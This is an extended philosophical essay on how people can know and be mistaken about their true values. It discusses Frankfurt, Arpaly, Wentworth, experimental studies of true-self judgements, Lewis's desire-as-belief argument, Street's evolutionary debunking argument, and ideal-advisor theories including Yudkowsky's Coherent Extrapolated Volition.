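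The regress threatens this view less. If someone asks Leo why his judgement counts, he can give reasons, such as what heroin has done to his health and his children, without first approving of his own judgement. But the view leaves less room for ignorance. Ana can usually find out what she judges to be good by thinking about surgery, much as Evans said people find out what they believe. She could still deceive herself, or overlook what her judgements imply.

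Watson's view also gives a lot of weight to opinions that may have little to do with what a person cares about, such as the opinion that flossing is desirable. Watson later accepted that someone can fully embrace an activity because she finds it thrilling, even if she doesn't think it best. A climber may believe she ought to spend her weekends on something more useful and still love climbing more than anything she thinks is better.

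Nomy Arpaly argues that what people feel and do can show what they care about even when they judge otherwise. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, as he was brought up to, that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to report Jim, but when he meets men looking for runaways, he lies to protect him. Afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do the right thing.

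By Watson's standard, Huck values respect for property, and his loyalty to Jim is an urge he failed to resist. If Huck also wishes his loyalty would stop moving him, Frankfurt has to treat it like Leo's craving. Arpaly thinks both accounts get Huck wrong. On their journey, Huck has seen that Jim hopes, worries and misses his family just as other people do. That is a good reason to help Jim, and it is why Huck helps him, although he would not call it a reason.

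With Timothy Schroeder, Arpaly proposed in 1999 that a motive belongs to a person to the extent that it fits with the rest of her beliefs and desires. The strongest feeling may therefore not be the true one. Leo's craving may fill his days and still conflict with nearly everything else he hopes for. Ana's case depends on details that the other accounts ignore. If she traded operations only after a night on call, she was probably tired. If she also remembered her ward patients' names, visited them on her days off and read about their illnesses, she may have valued looking after them, and surgery may have been an ambition she took over from her father.

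Arpaly's account leaves more room for ignorance than the others. Huck knows what he did and what he felt, but he wrongly thinks his concern for Jim is weakness. The account's disadvantage is that motives can fit with the rest of a person to different degrees. If Ana's care for her patients and her ambition fit about equally well, there may be no fact about which is her true value.

Frankfurt and Arpaly are partly answering different questions. Ana can endorse her ambition while caring more about her patients, and she can be wrong about either. If she wants to know whether to take the exam again, what she cares about is probably the better guide, because her resolve hasn't made her want to operate.

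### Yearning and "goodness"

John Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, proposed a simpler test in November 2025. He suggests that you can find out what you value by imagining something and noticing how strongly you yearn for it. His examples include a mathematical theory of how minds are structured and a really great night of dancing. He contrasts values with "goodness", his term for the messages people spread about what others should value. A gay man whose society condemns homosexuality is still attracted to men, and the condemnation may only add shame to the attraction.

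Wentworth accepts that people can be wrong about their values, since they may think they value something a lot and later realise they value it only a little. He also warns against ignoring conventional morality and doing whatever appeals at the moment, which can leave people friendless or broke. His follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (johnswentworth, 2025), compares goodness to a religion that someone can reject as a whole while keeping its useful rules, such as those against theft and murder.

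Readers raised several objections. One had a firm and considered commitment to helping sick friends, but found the thought of buying and delivering their groceries merely annoying. Another cared a great deal about having a room to sleep in, but felt almost nothing when he thought about it. Wentworth's practice suggests a partial answer. When he thinks about his mathematical theory, he first feels a slight aversion because he has tried and failed to produce one. He sets this aside and imagines the finished theory. The first reader could similarly imagine the friend well fed and recovering. But this doesn't answer the objection about the room, because people often stop yearning for what they are sure of keeping.

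Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth had overlooked social norms that people have made their own. His example is a twelve-year-old girl who thinks crop tops with giant sweatpants look wonderful. She picked up this style from older teenagers and celebrities, but she is deeply enthusiastic about it and would be insulted to hear that she was only copying them. Wentworth replied that the style is among her values if it arouses the yearning on its own, wherever she got the idea, but that if she mostly yearns to be liked, she values being liked.

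Ana could apply this distinction by imagining that she operates for thirty years in a town where nobody, including her father, would ever hear about it. If that doesn't appeal to her, she probably wanted admiration. But the reply also weakens Wentworth's contrast between values and goodness. From childhood, approval and imitation shape what people yearn for, so many of the messages he calls goodness end up among their values. One critic compared his two categories to sorting computers into laptops and those that run Unix, since values are a type of feeling and goodness is defined by its source.

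Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals but whose parents taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth's view seems to imply that the sadist should follow his parents' teaching only if doing so would let him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth answered that the sadist would have practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. He thinks people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be the one universal good. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said he would try to stop people from acting on values that harm others.

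Wentworth's answer is consistent if he means only to describe the sadist's actual values. It doesn't follow that the sadist ought to have those values. But Wentworth also advises people to discard most of what they have learned about goodness and follow their values, and Wei Dai's case is a strong objection to that advice. Wei Dai thinks both yearning and moral teaching may be sources of his real values, and that he would need to do much more philosophy to work out what they are.

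Addicts like Leo pose the most serious difficulty. If Leo yearns for heroin above everything else, Wentworth's test makes it his greatest value. Wentworth seems to accept this. He says heroin can overwrite a person's values, and that someone who foresees this has reason to avoid the drug but no particular reason to undo the change once it has happened. One reader complained that this treats the addict like the gay man, since both yearn for something their society condemns. The reader thinks the addict is right that he wants to be rid of his desire, whereas the gay man would be mistaken if he thought the same about his.

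This combines Lewis's idea with ignorance of one's second-order desires, and it may be true of many such men. But both say they want to lose a desire, and the reader offers no test to show that only one of them is wrong. He denies relying on his own approval, because he would say the same about sexual tastes he thinks society should stigmatise. Experiments suggest that people's approval often does affect such judgements.

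### How observers choose between motives

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested a case much like the gay man's. Some participants read about a man who desired other men but had concluded, on reflection, that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt disgust at homosexuality but had concluded that it was acceptable. Liberals tended to count only the accepting belief as part of the man's true self, and conservatives only the condemning one. If participants had identified the true self with reflection, they would have counted the belief in both stories, and if they had identified it with feeling, they would have counted it in neither.

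Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two other studies from the same paper with 803 Americans. Each participant read short descriptions of people who had changed, four for the better, four for the worse and four in a neutral way, such as switching to a different kind of computer. For each change, participants chose whether it came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" made up of things learned from society, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the four improvements to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the four changes for the worse and 1.5 of the four neutral ones.

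One of the descriptions was about alcoholism. About 65% of participants who read about a change for the better attributed it to the person's true self, compared with 35% of those who read about a change for the worse. The pattern had exceptions. When participants had to choose one of the three answers, more of them saw the true self in a boss who changed for the worse than in one who improved.

The other study used political changes, such as a sexist person coming to believe in equality or an unpatriotic person becoming patriotic. Participants rated how far the change showed the person's true self emerging, on a nine-point scale.

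| | Average rating by liberals | Average rating by conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Change towards liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Change towards conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

This effect was much larger than in the original study. The difference between good and bad changes was also clear, though a change's moral character had a smaller overall effect than in the original.

In other ways too, people seem to treat morality as central to who someone is. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments by Strohminger and Nichols, who asked adults to imagine that another person's traits had changed. The participants thought that changes in moral traits, such as empathy, would alter the person more than changes in personality traits, such as shyness. In later work, Strohminger and Nichols found that friends and relatives of people with diseases such as Alzheimer's were most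 likely to say that the patient was no longer the same person if they had seen his moral character change.

The same pattern appears when experimenters ask what a person values. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), 54 students each read one of two stories. In one, based loosely on Huckleberry Finn, a man believes that he should favour his own race but sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally, acts on the feeling and wishes he could be rid of it. The other story swaps the belief and the feeling. Students agreed more that the first man "actually values" equality than that the second man values discrimination, averaging 4.41 and 6.63 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). They gave the two men similar ratings for how far their feelings and beliefs drew them towards the value in question,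 so they seem to have understood that the men's psychology was alike.

Frankfurt's account would give the same answer about both men, since neither wants to have the feeling he acts on. Another experiment, with 327 people, suggests that ordinary talk of a true self doesn't follow Frankfurt's account. Participants thought that someone who did a good deed on impulse had less desire to have that impulse than someone who did the same thing deliberately (5.53 against 6.76 out of 9). Yet they thought the deed reflected each person's true self about equally (7.14 against 7.18).

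### Does this debunk true values?

The experiments are strong evidence that we should be careful when other people tell us what someone wants deep down. Liberals and conservatives read the same description of a man and reached opposite conclusions. If they were describing his actual values, they could not all be right. Ana's friends could make the same mistake. They may say that she always wanted to be a surgeon if they think surgery is a noble career, or that she never did if they think she neglected her children.

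But observers' bias doesn't show that there is nothing to observe. Football supporters disagree about fouls depending on which team they support, but a player may still have committed one. The participants also had only a few sentences to go on, and some told Lee and Feldman that they needed to know why the person had changed. Approval probably affects people's judgements less when they know more about the person, as they would if they had read Ana's diary.

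Joshua Knobe, one of the psychologists who ran these studies, has suggested that the ordinary idea of a true self involves a judgement about which lives are worth living, so people who use it may not be trying to describe psychology at all. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) reports his example of Mark Pierpont, a Christian who fought his own attraction to men. On Knobe's account, people who disagree about which side of Pierpont was real are disagreeing about whether a gay life is valuable, and neither side need have misread him. Noah Millman replied that the real Pierpont was the man in conflict, since the desire and the resistance were both his own. That seems a fair description of someone whose conflicting motives fit equally well with the rest of him.

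Knobe's suggestion can't be the whole explanation, because people also draw conclusions about feelings from what they believe about the true self. In their last experiment, Newman and colleagues told some participants that a man was fundamentally good and others that he was fundamentally evil, then described him living a bad life and feeling satisfied with it. Participants who were told he was evil thought he was happier. If they had used "happy" only to express approval, they should have been at least as reluctant to call the evil man happy. So people do treat the true self as a psychological fact, but their moral views influence what they think that fact is. The evidence is weaker for judgements about what someone values. Telling participants that the man was evil barely changed whether they thought he valued discrimination, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

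None of this refutes Frankfurt, Watson, Lewis or Arpaly as long as they are proposing what we should mean by a person's values. Whether Leo wants to lose his craving doesn't depend on who is watching him. But philosophers support these accounts with examples, and readers usually approve of the motive that is supposed to be the person's true value. We want Leo to give up heroin and Huck to save Jim, so these examples may seem more convincing than they should.

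We can correct for this by considering a case in which the agent's belief is decent and his motive is not. Suppose a manager sincerely believes in racial equality, but his contempt for some of his staff affects whom he trusts, what he remembers and whom he promotes. If Huck's loyalty shows what he cares about in spite of his opinions, the manager's contempt shows what he cares about too. This is consistent with Arpaly's account, and Frankfurt's allows that someone who wholeheartedly wants to be cruel identifies with his cruelty. Someone who accepts such results only when the motive is decent is judging which values are correct rather than which values the agent has.

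People may be biased about themselves as well. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate how morally good true selves were, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave their own 83 and the average person's 72. If Ana now thinks teaching is the better life, she may be too ready to believe she was a teacher at heart all along. What she noticed and did on the wards while she still hoped to be a surgeon is better evidence.

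## Can a value be true or false in the way a belief is?

Suppose Ana's friends agree that she values a comfortable and admired life, but her aunt thinks this is the wrong thing to value. When Ana gets the date of an exam wrong, the calendar shows her mistake. If her aunt is right, something must also make Ana's values mistaken, and philosophers disagree about whether anything could.

### A shopping list and a detective's notes

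The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a desire cannot be true or false in the way a belief can. A belief is false when it misrepresents the world, but a desire doesn't represent anything, so it cannot be false. Hume concluded that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He accepted that people call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, as when someone wants to drink petrol because they think it is gin, but he thought only the belief was at fault.

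Hume went too far in saying that desires represent nothing, since a desire for tea is about tea. An example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) improves his argument. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man bought margarine. The detective's list is wrong, but the man's mistake is in what he bought. Both lists are about groceries, but only the detective's is supposed to match whatever is in the basket. Humeans, who follow Hume on this, think beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopping list.

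On this view, Ana can still be wrong about what she values. Her belief that she wants to be a surgeon is false if she doesn't want to be one. But a Humean denies that her values themselves could be false.

### Desires that fit their objects

Franz Brentano argued in 1889 that love and hatred can be correct or incorrect, much as judgements can, and that a thing is good if it is correct to love it. A. C. Ewing and others later developed this idea into fitting-attitude theories, according to which something is good if it is fitting to favour it.

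A woman may be terrified of a spider she knows is harmless. She has no false belief about the spider, but her fear doesn't fit it. On this view, a desire could fail to fit its object in the same way.

The comparison is imperfect, because we can explain what makes a spider dangerous without mentioning fear. A fitting-attitude theorist explains goodness in terms of fitting desires, so she can't then explain which desires are fitting by saying that their objects are good. She must also exclude reasons for having a desire that don't make it fitting. Suppose a demon will torture Ana's children unless she wants a saucer of mud for its own sake. Ana has an excellent reason to want the mud, but the threat doesn't make it any better. Similarly, Ana's training would have been easier if she had loved surgery. That was a reason to try to love it, but not evidence that surgery was worth loving.

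Other philosophers think that to desire something is to see it as good. Graham Oddie, for instance, treats desires as experiences of value. A desire is then accurate if its object is as good as it looks. A Humean can agree that people see what they want as good, but argue that it looks good only because they want it.

If these appearances are ever accurate, there must be facts about what is good. Robust realists say there are such facts and that they don't depend on what anyone wants or thinks. On this view, Ana's aunt could be right even if Ana, on reflection, never came to agree with her.

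### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's operation would hurt more, and that he will mind the pain as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, even though the man knows his actual values and has no false beliefs about the operations.

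Realists can explain why by saying that agony is bad on any day of the week and that the man fails to respond to that fact. A fitting-attitude theorist can say that his indifference doesn't fit its object.

A Humean can criticise the man only by appealing to things he wants. On Monday, he might pay £10 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, he would pay another £10 to move it back, leaving him with his original operation and £20 less. Sharon Street, whose defence of the man is the subject of *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), notes that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. There is no such conflict if he is still indifferent when Tuesday arrives, but if he doesn't mind the pain at all while he is having it, it is doubtful that he is in agony.

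The Humean can say that the man seems irrational because we are imagining either someone divided against himself or someone who doesn't really suffer. This is a good explanation of much of the example's appeal. But on Monday the man knows he will be screaming the next day, and he shrugs. The shrug seems wrong in itself, even if he never pays anyone to move the operation, while a Humean has to say that it is only very strange. This counts against the view, though it is hard to know how far to trust our reaction to a man so unlike anyone we have met.

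### Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, take Hume to have held that no belief rationally requires any particular desire. His opponents might reply that a rational person wants a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. David Lewis, who defined valuing as desiring to desire, stated this idea precisely in 1988 and called it the desire-as-belief thesis:

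V(A) = C(A is good).

Here V(A) is how strongly a person desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is her credence, or degree of belief. In this version, things are either good or not good, with nothing in between. Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with the standard rule for learning from evidence. His simpler argument, from 1996, goes as follows, where A is the claim that Ana becomes a surgeon.

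1. According to the thesis, V(A) equals Ana's credence that A is good.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change V(A).
3. The thesis must still hold after she learns A. By then, her credence that A is good is C(A is good | A), which means her credence that A is good given that A is true.
4. So C(A is good | A) must equal C(A is good).

In other words, learning that she will become a surgeon must not affect Ana's credence that this would be good. Her credences may meet this condition at first, but other evidence can change that. Suppose a friend who is never wrong tells her that she will become a surgeon, or that it would be good if she did, or both. This rules out one of four possibilities, that she won't become a surgeon and it wouldn't be good if she did. Under the standard rule, she should raise her credence in the other three proportionally.

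| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes a surgeon, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She becomes a surgeon, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not, but it would be good if she did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not, and it would not be good if she did | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the friend speaks, Ana's credence that becoming a surgeon is good is 1/2, both unconditionally and given that she becomes one. After the friend speaks, her unconditional credence rises to 2/3, but her conditional credence remains 1/2 because the first two rows are still equally likely. According to the thesis, she should now desire a surgeon's career to degree 2/3, but only to degree 1/2 once she learns that she will have it. This contradicts the second step.

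Saying that desires only roughly match beliefs doesn't help. Suppose Ana starts with a 2% credence that she will become a surgeon and a 50% credence that becoming one would be good, both if she becomes one and if she doesn't. The friend's remark then raises her credence that it would be good to 98%, but her credence that it would be good given that she becomes a surgeon stays at 50%.

Lewis defended the second step by considering possibilities described in full detail, including what is good in them. In a passage quoted in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015), he imagines that pain is the only good and that everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. He says this would be good, so he values the possibility highly, though he gives it almost no credence. If the value of each detailed possibility depends only on what is true in it, including what is good, V(A)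 is an average of the values of the ways A could be true. Learning A doesn't change how likely those ways are relative to one another, so it doesn't change the average.

### What Lewis's argument leaves standing

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the second step. On the usual reading of the decision theory that Lewis used, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day gains little from hearing that she will, so the value of the news falls as she becomes more certain of it. Lewis could reply that he is measuring how good things would be if A were true, not how welcome the news would be. His opponents can then ask why desire has to work that way.

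Bradley and Stefánsson also have a more direct objection to the thesis. Two friends have fallen overboard, and you are 90% sure that it would be good to save the first. According to the thesis, you desire her rescue to degree 0.9. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, which would require a credence of 1.8, but credences cannot exceed 1. This objection refutes the simple version of the thesis whether or not Lewis's proof succeeds. But the problem arises because the simple version treats goodness as all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. Saving both friends can have twice the expected goodness of saving one, and Broome argues that Humeans and their opponents can both accept his proposal.

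Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the second step but limit what people can learn. They treat facts about what happens and facts about what is good as independent, and show that the thesis still holds after someone learns any evidence that concerns only what happens. The friend's remark to Ana mixes the two kinds of fact, so their proof doesn't cover it. Much of our actual evidence about value is mixed in this way. If Ana knows that a wise colleague will recommend surgery to her only if it would be good for her, she learns both kinds of fact from the recommendation. Bradley and List accept that cases like this may exist, and say it is no surprise if learning A then changes how much someone desires A.

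Another reply, from Huw Price, replaces the credence that A is good with the credence that A is good given A. Ana would then desire a surgeon's career to degree 1/2 both before and after her friend speaks. Lewis objected that this makes every rational person desire the same thing, namely that something objectively good should happen. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, answers that "good" could pick out something different for each person, so rational people with the same beliefs could still want different things. Campbell also points out that Lewis never tried to refute the view that everyone rational aims at one objective good. Lewis even called that view comparatively unproblematic, so his proof doesn't count against the version a robust realist would most want.

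Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it keeps the meaning of "A is good" fixed while Ana's credences change. If she means that she approves of A, or that A meets her own standards, then her claim can change with her state of mind, and her credence in it can continue to match her desire. Lewis thought this was too easy, because for almost any desire, the person believes some claim to the same degree. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established ethical theories already make "good" or "right" depend on the speaker or agent. One says that the right act is the one that can be expected to do the most good according to the agent's own beliefs, which allows goodness itself to be objective. But if "good" just means "what I approve of", then Ana's belief that surgery is good is a belief about what she approves of.

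Lewis's proof therefore counts against one exact equation between desire and belief, but it doesn't show that desires have nothing to match. Fear of a spider can be unfitting even though the strength of the fear doesn't equal anyone's credence that the spider is dangerous, and a fitting-attitude theorist can say the same about desires. Even if the equation had held, it wouldn't have proved realism, because all the beliefs about what is good might have been false.

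### Where did our values come from?

Realists also have to explain how people could know facts about value. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and asks how this influence relates to the truths about value that realists think are independent of what people value.

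A realist might say that natural selection shaped our values independently of the truth about what is valuable. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if our values had ended up near that truth. Or he might say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what is good. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants, and this explains why parents care, whether or not children are worth caring about. A Humean avoids the problem because he doesn't think our values had to match an independent truth.

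*Darwin and moral realism* argues that evolution gives realists no new worry, whether or not pain is usually bad. Natural selection made us dislike pain because creatures that dislike it avoid injury, not because pain is bad. If pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad, our attitudes match the truth anyway. If pain is not usually bad, evolution has left us with mistaken attitudes, and the realist should accept that we know little about value.

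This shows that realism and evolution are consistent, but not which case we are in. We have to rely on the attitudes Street is questioning to decide that pain is bad. Realists can reply that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. The reply is fairly convincing for pain, which seems bad to nearly everyone who has felt it. It is less helpful to Ana's aunt, because nothing similar explains how anyone would have come to recognise that a surgeon's life is better than a comfortable one.

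### Is there a truth about dancing?

Even philosophers who are realists about pain or justice usually make an exception for personal tastes. In an example from Mark Schroeder, Ronnie has a reason to go to a party with dancing because he loves to dance, while another man has a reason to stay away because he hates it. Their reasons seem to differ only because their tastes do. Thomas Nagel, himself a realist, said it would be "dotty" to think that the value in such cases came from the things themselves.

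In *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, Kirwin (2023) defends the dotty view. She imagines several people walking into a professor's study. The caretaker notices a banana skin in the waste-paper basket, a botanist notices a rare orchid, and a detective notices that someone has cleaned the room too well. They see different things because they have different kinds of expertise, but everything they see is really there. Kirwin thinks people have expertise about value too. Ronnie can appreciate something good in dancing that the other man can't, though he may miss things the other man appreciates.

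The main objection is that the man who hates dancing hasn't made a mistake, and Kirwin agrees that he hasn't. A colour-blind person can't see certain things, but she isn't wrong about colour unless she makes false judgements about it. Similarly, the man can miss the value of dancing without being mistaken, and it doesn't follow that he ought to enjoy it. Liking dancing also doesn't commit Ronnie to thinking it better than everything else.

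Kirwin's account fits how some changes of taste feel. When she came to like Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that they had always had a depth she had been unable to see. She has also lost her taste for the European art-house films she loved in her twenties, and now watches crime series instead. She still believes the films are good, but it is as if she were taking her younger self's word for it.

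These experiences are weak evidence for realism, and Kirwin doesn't claim that only a realist can explain them. A woman who acquires a taste for whisky may feel that she has discovered something in it when only her palate's response has changed. If expertise about value is a way of seeing, people should also be able to see value that isn't there, and Kirwin accepts that parents sometimes find a horrible trait charming in their own child. But for most tastes, nobody knows how to check which of two people is seeing clearly, so it is hard to say what facts about value would add beyond the differences between the two people.

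On Kirwin's account, surgery may still be worth a life's devotion and Ana may be poor at appreciating it, a possibility her aunt overlooks. Ana's relief would then be evidence about her own abilities rather than about whether surgery is worthwhile.

### Ignorant of what?

Suppose Rosa has always hated dancing. At forty, she tries tango, loves it and says she was wrong about dancing all her life. Humeans, realists and others would disagree about what she had been missing.

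A Humean would say that any fact Rosa missed was a fact about herself. If she had long had a disposition to enjoy moving to music with a partner, then she was ignorant of something about herself, and a friend who knew her well might have guessed it. If the lessons created her enthusiasm, she has changed, and there was nothing for her to miss. Either way, the truth about Rosa's values doesn't depend on how good dancing is.

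For a realist like Kirwin, the fact Rosa was missing at thirty was about dancing, so she could have known all her own desires and feelings and still not known it. She might even have learned it from other people without coming to like dancing, just as Kirwin believes that opera is valuable but has little feel for it. A fitting-attitude theorist could also say that Rosa knew her own mind, but would say she lacked a response that dancing merits. If desires are appearances of goodness, Rosa might not have noticed that dancing appealed to her, or it might not have appealed to her even though it was good.

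The two kinds of ignorance are the same if "good" means "what I approve of", because Rosa can then be wrong about whether dancing is good only by being wrong about what she approves of. Idealizing accounts, which define what is good for Rosa as what an improved version of her would want, also bring the two close together. On the view in *The Primacy of the Passions*, people create value by reflecting on their desires and giving them order, rather than perceiving it. If Rosa had never reflected on how dancing fitted in with her other desires, it may not yet have had a value for her to be ignorant of.

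## Are true values the ones an agent would hold after ideal reflection?

At thirty, Rosa still hated tango. Some philosophers would say that dancing was already good for her if a version of her who knew what tango was like would have wanted to dance. They hope to explain how people can be wrong about what to value without supposing that values exist outside anyone's mind.

Carlsmith calls this view idealizing subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values*. It holds that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to an agent, if and only if the agent would favour it after a specified idealization, and that this is what makes it valuable. The idealization might include full information, vivid imagination, freedom from bias or greater consistency.

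The words "and because" distinguish the view from realism. A realist might also believe that a fully informed Rosa would favour exactly what is good. But he would say she would favour dancing because she sees that it is good, whereas a subjectivist says dancing is good for her because she would favour it.

The values an agent would hold after ideal reflection are the correct values for her, not the ones she actually holds. Rosa would value dancing after such reflection, but at thirty she didn't value it, because she neither cared about it nor let it guide her choices. Still, the standard that makes dancing a correct value for her comes from her own psychology rather than from morality or her family. What she would want after reflection may even be a fact about her now, just as a sugar lump is soluble before anyone puts it in tea. This is why it is tempting to say that she "really" wanted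 to dance all along.

Subjectivism without idealization leaves almost no room for error. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out that if an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it, then any moral attitude you hold is right for you. You could never improve your views, so you would have no reason to reflect on them.

### Four versions of the improved self

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive this treatment, and a thing is good if it is rational to want it. Suppose a man has disliked all dogs since one bit him as a child. His dislike is irrational if it would fade once he had dwelt on how rarely dogs bite. Nobody tells the man what to want, because Brandt allows only facts and logic into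 the treatment.

But a fully informed person may have different needs from the person she advises. Someone who knows everything wouldn't need the guidebook that a lost tourist needs. Peter Railton therefore asked in 1986 what the informed self would want the actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie, considering what he would want if he were back in the real Lonnie's position, would want him to drink clear fluids. Philosophers call accounts like this ideal-advisor theories.

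Michael Smith used Watson's example of a squash player to show why we should distinguish what a perfectly rational agent would do from what he would advise his actual self to do. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he would advise his furious actual self to leave the court at once, because if he came close enough to shake hands, he might hit his opponent with the racquet.

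In 1989, Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he meant imagining it as fully as possible. To find out whether a sober life is a value for him, Leo would have to imagine living one in full detail and see whether he then wanted to want it. Lewis accepted that people's dispositions might differ, in which case something would be a value only for some of them.

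Smith demanded more in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and her desires form a coherent whole in which general desires help to justify particular ones. A person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her actual self to do. Smith also thought that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances. If they would not, nobody has reasons of the kind he described.

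These theories could conflict in Ana's case. Her desire to operate might persist no matter how many facts about surgery she vividly considered, and so pass Brandt's test. But an advisor who knew how badly she copes with nights on call might want the actual Ana to teach.

### Fred and the diamond

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to what a very powerful AI system should do for humanity. He starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but that his "volition" is box B.

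He gives several reasons why handing over box A would not really help Fred. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would later wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons all favour box B, but in other cases such reasons do not all favour the same choice. Dora's later approval would support either choice about having a child, while what she wants now favours staying childless.

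Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists three ways to extend a person's thinking: imagining that she knows more facts, has considered more arguments, or understands and controls herself better. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone who campaigns to ban green shoes, and believes he does so out of kindness, might stop if a printout of his emotions showed him how bitter he was towards people who wear them.

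On this version, what is right for a person depends on the mind she has now. A pill that made her want to murder children would not make murder right, just as a pill that changed how many apples she saw on a table would not change the number of apples. So she can't make her values correct by arranging to have different ones. But we then need to know which changes are like the pill and which are like the long talk about revenge.

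Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how much to trust an extrapolation, though he calls them provisional.

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | If Fred gets a banana he won't want it, and if he doesn't he will complain |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person | Fred would readily agree that he wants box B |

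At medium distance, Fred would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious to him. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is simply hatred of Steve. Fred also thinks hatred never justifies killing, hopes to outgrow his hatred, and would be horrified by the plan if he had less of it. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition and classifies this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

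Most readers will agree, but perhaps mainly because they approve of the result. Suppose instead that Fred pities Steve but considers pity a weakness he hopes to outgrow, and that a harder Fred would kill Steve without regret. The same method would then count the killing as part of Fred's volition, so it doesn't guarantee that an improved person is a nicer one.

Yudkowsky also warns that a friend should not act on an extrapolation that Fred would reject after hearing the argument, because people extrapolate badly and like to run other people's lives. He admits that a person's volition can't be observed directly, so someone has to specify a procedure for working it out. A procedure that imagined Fred as something entirely unlike himself, such as a plant, and interpreted its movements would not be acceptable.

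### Could one advisor know what every life is like?

David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single mind could hold all the experiences an ideal advisor would need. To compare Ana's possible lives, her advisor would have to know what living each one is like, but some experiences depend on not having had others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of living the wider society offers. An advisor who remembers living in Manhattan can't fully know what that person's life is like, because not knowing the alternatives is part of the experience.

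We might give the advisor each life in turn, erase her memory after each one, and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would produce a reliable judge. After so many extraordinary lives, she might see her ordinary self as we would see someone with severe brain damage, and even think that self would be better off dead. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person can appreciate some lives only if she has a particular character. A woman who could appreciate a nun's life and a gambler's equally well might differ so much from Ana that Ana would have no reason to take her advice.

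A defender can reply that an advisor doesn't need to relive a life to judge it. Adults can sensibly compare their lives with their childhoods even though they can no longer see the world as a child does. The advisor could also compare two lives at a time, which would require less of her.

This is a good reply if we only want advice, since a friend who knows most of the facts can still advise Ana well. But in these theories, the advisor's preference is what makes a life good for Ana, so even if the advisor misunderstands the nun's life, there is no separate standard that could make her preference mistaken. The theorist therefore has to say how much ignorance is acceptable without appealing to which life is really better.

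### Photographs and tables

In one of Carlsmith's examples, Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity instead of buying a grand piano would probably save several lives. He is inclined to buy the piano, but he would donate the money if he imagined those lives more vividly.

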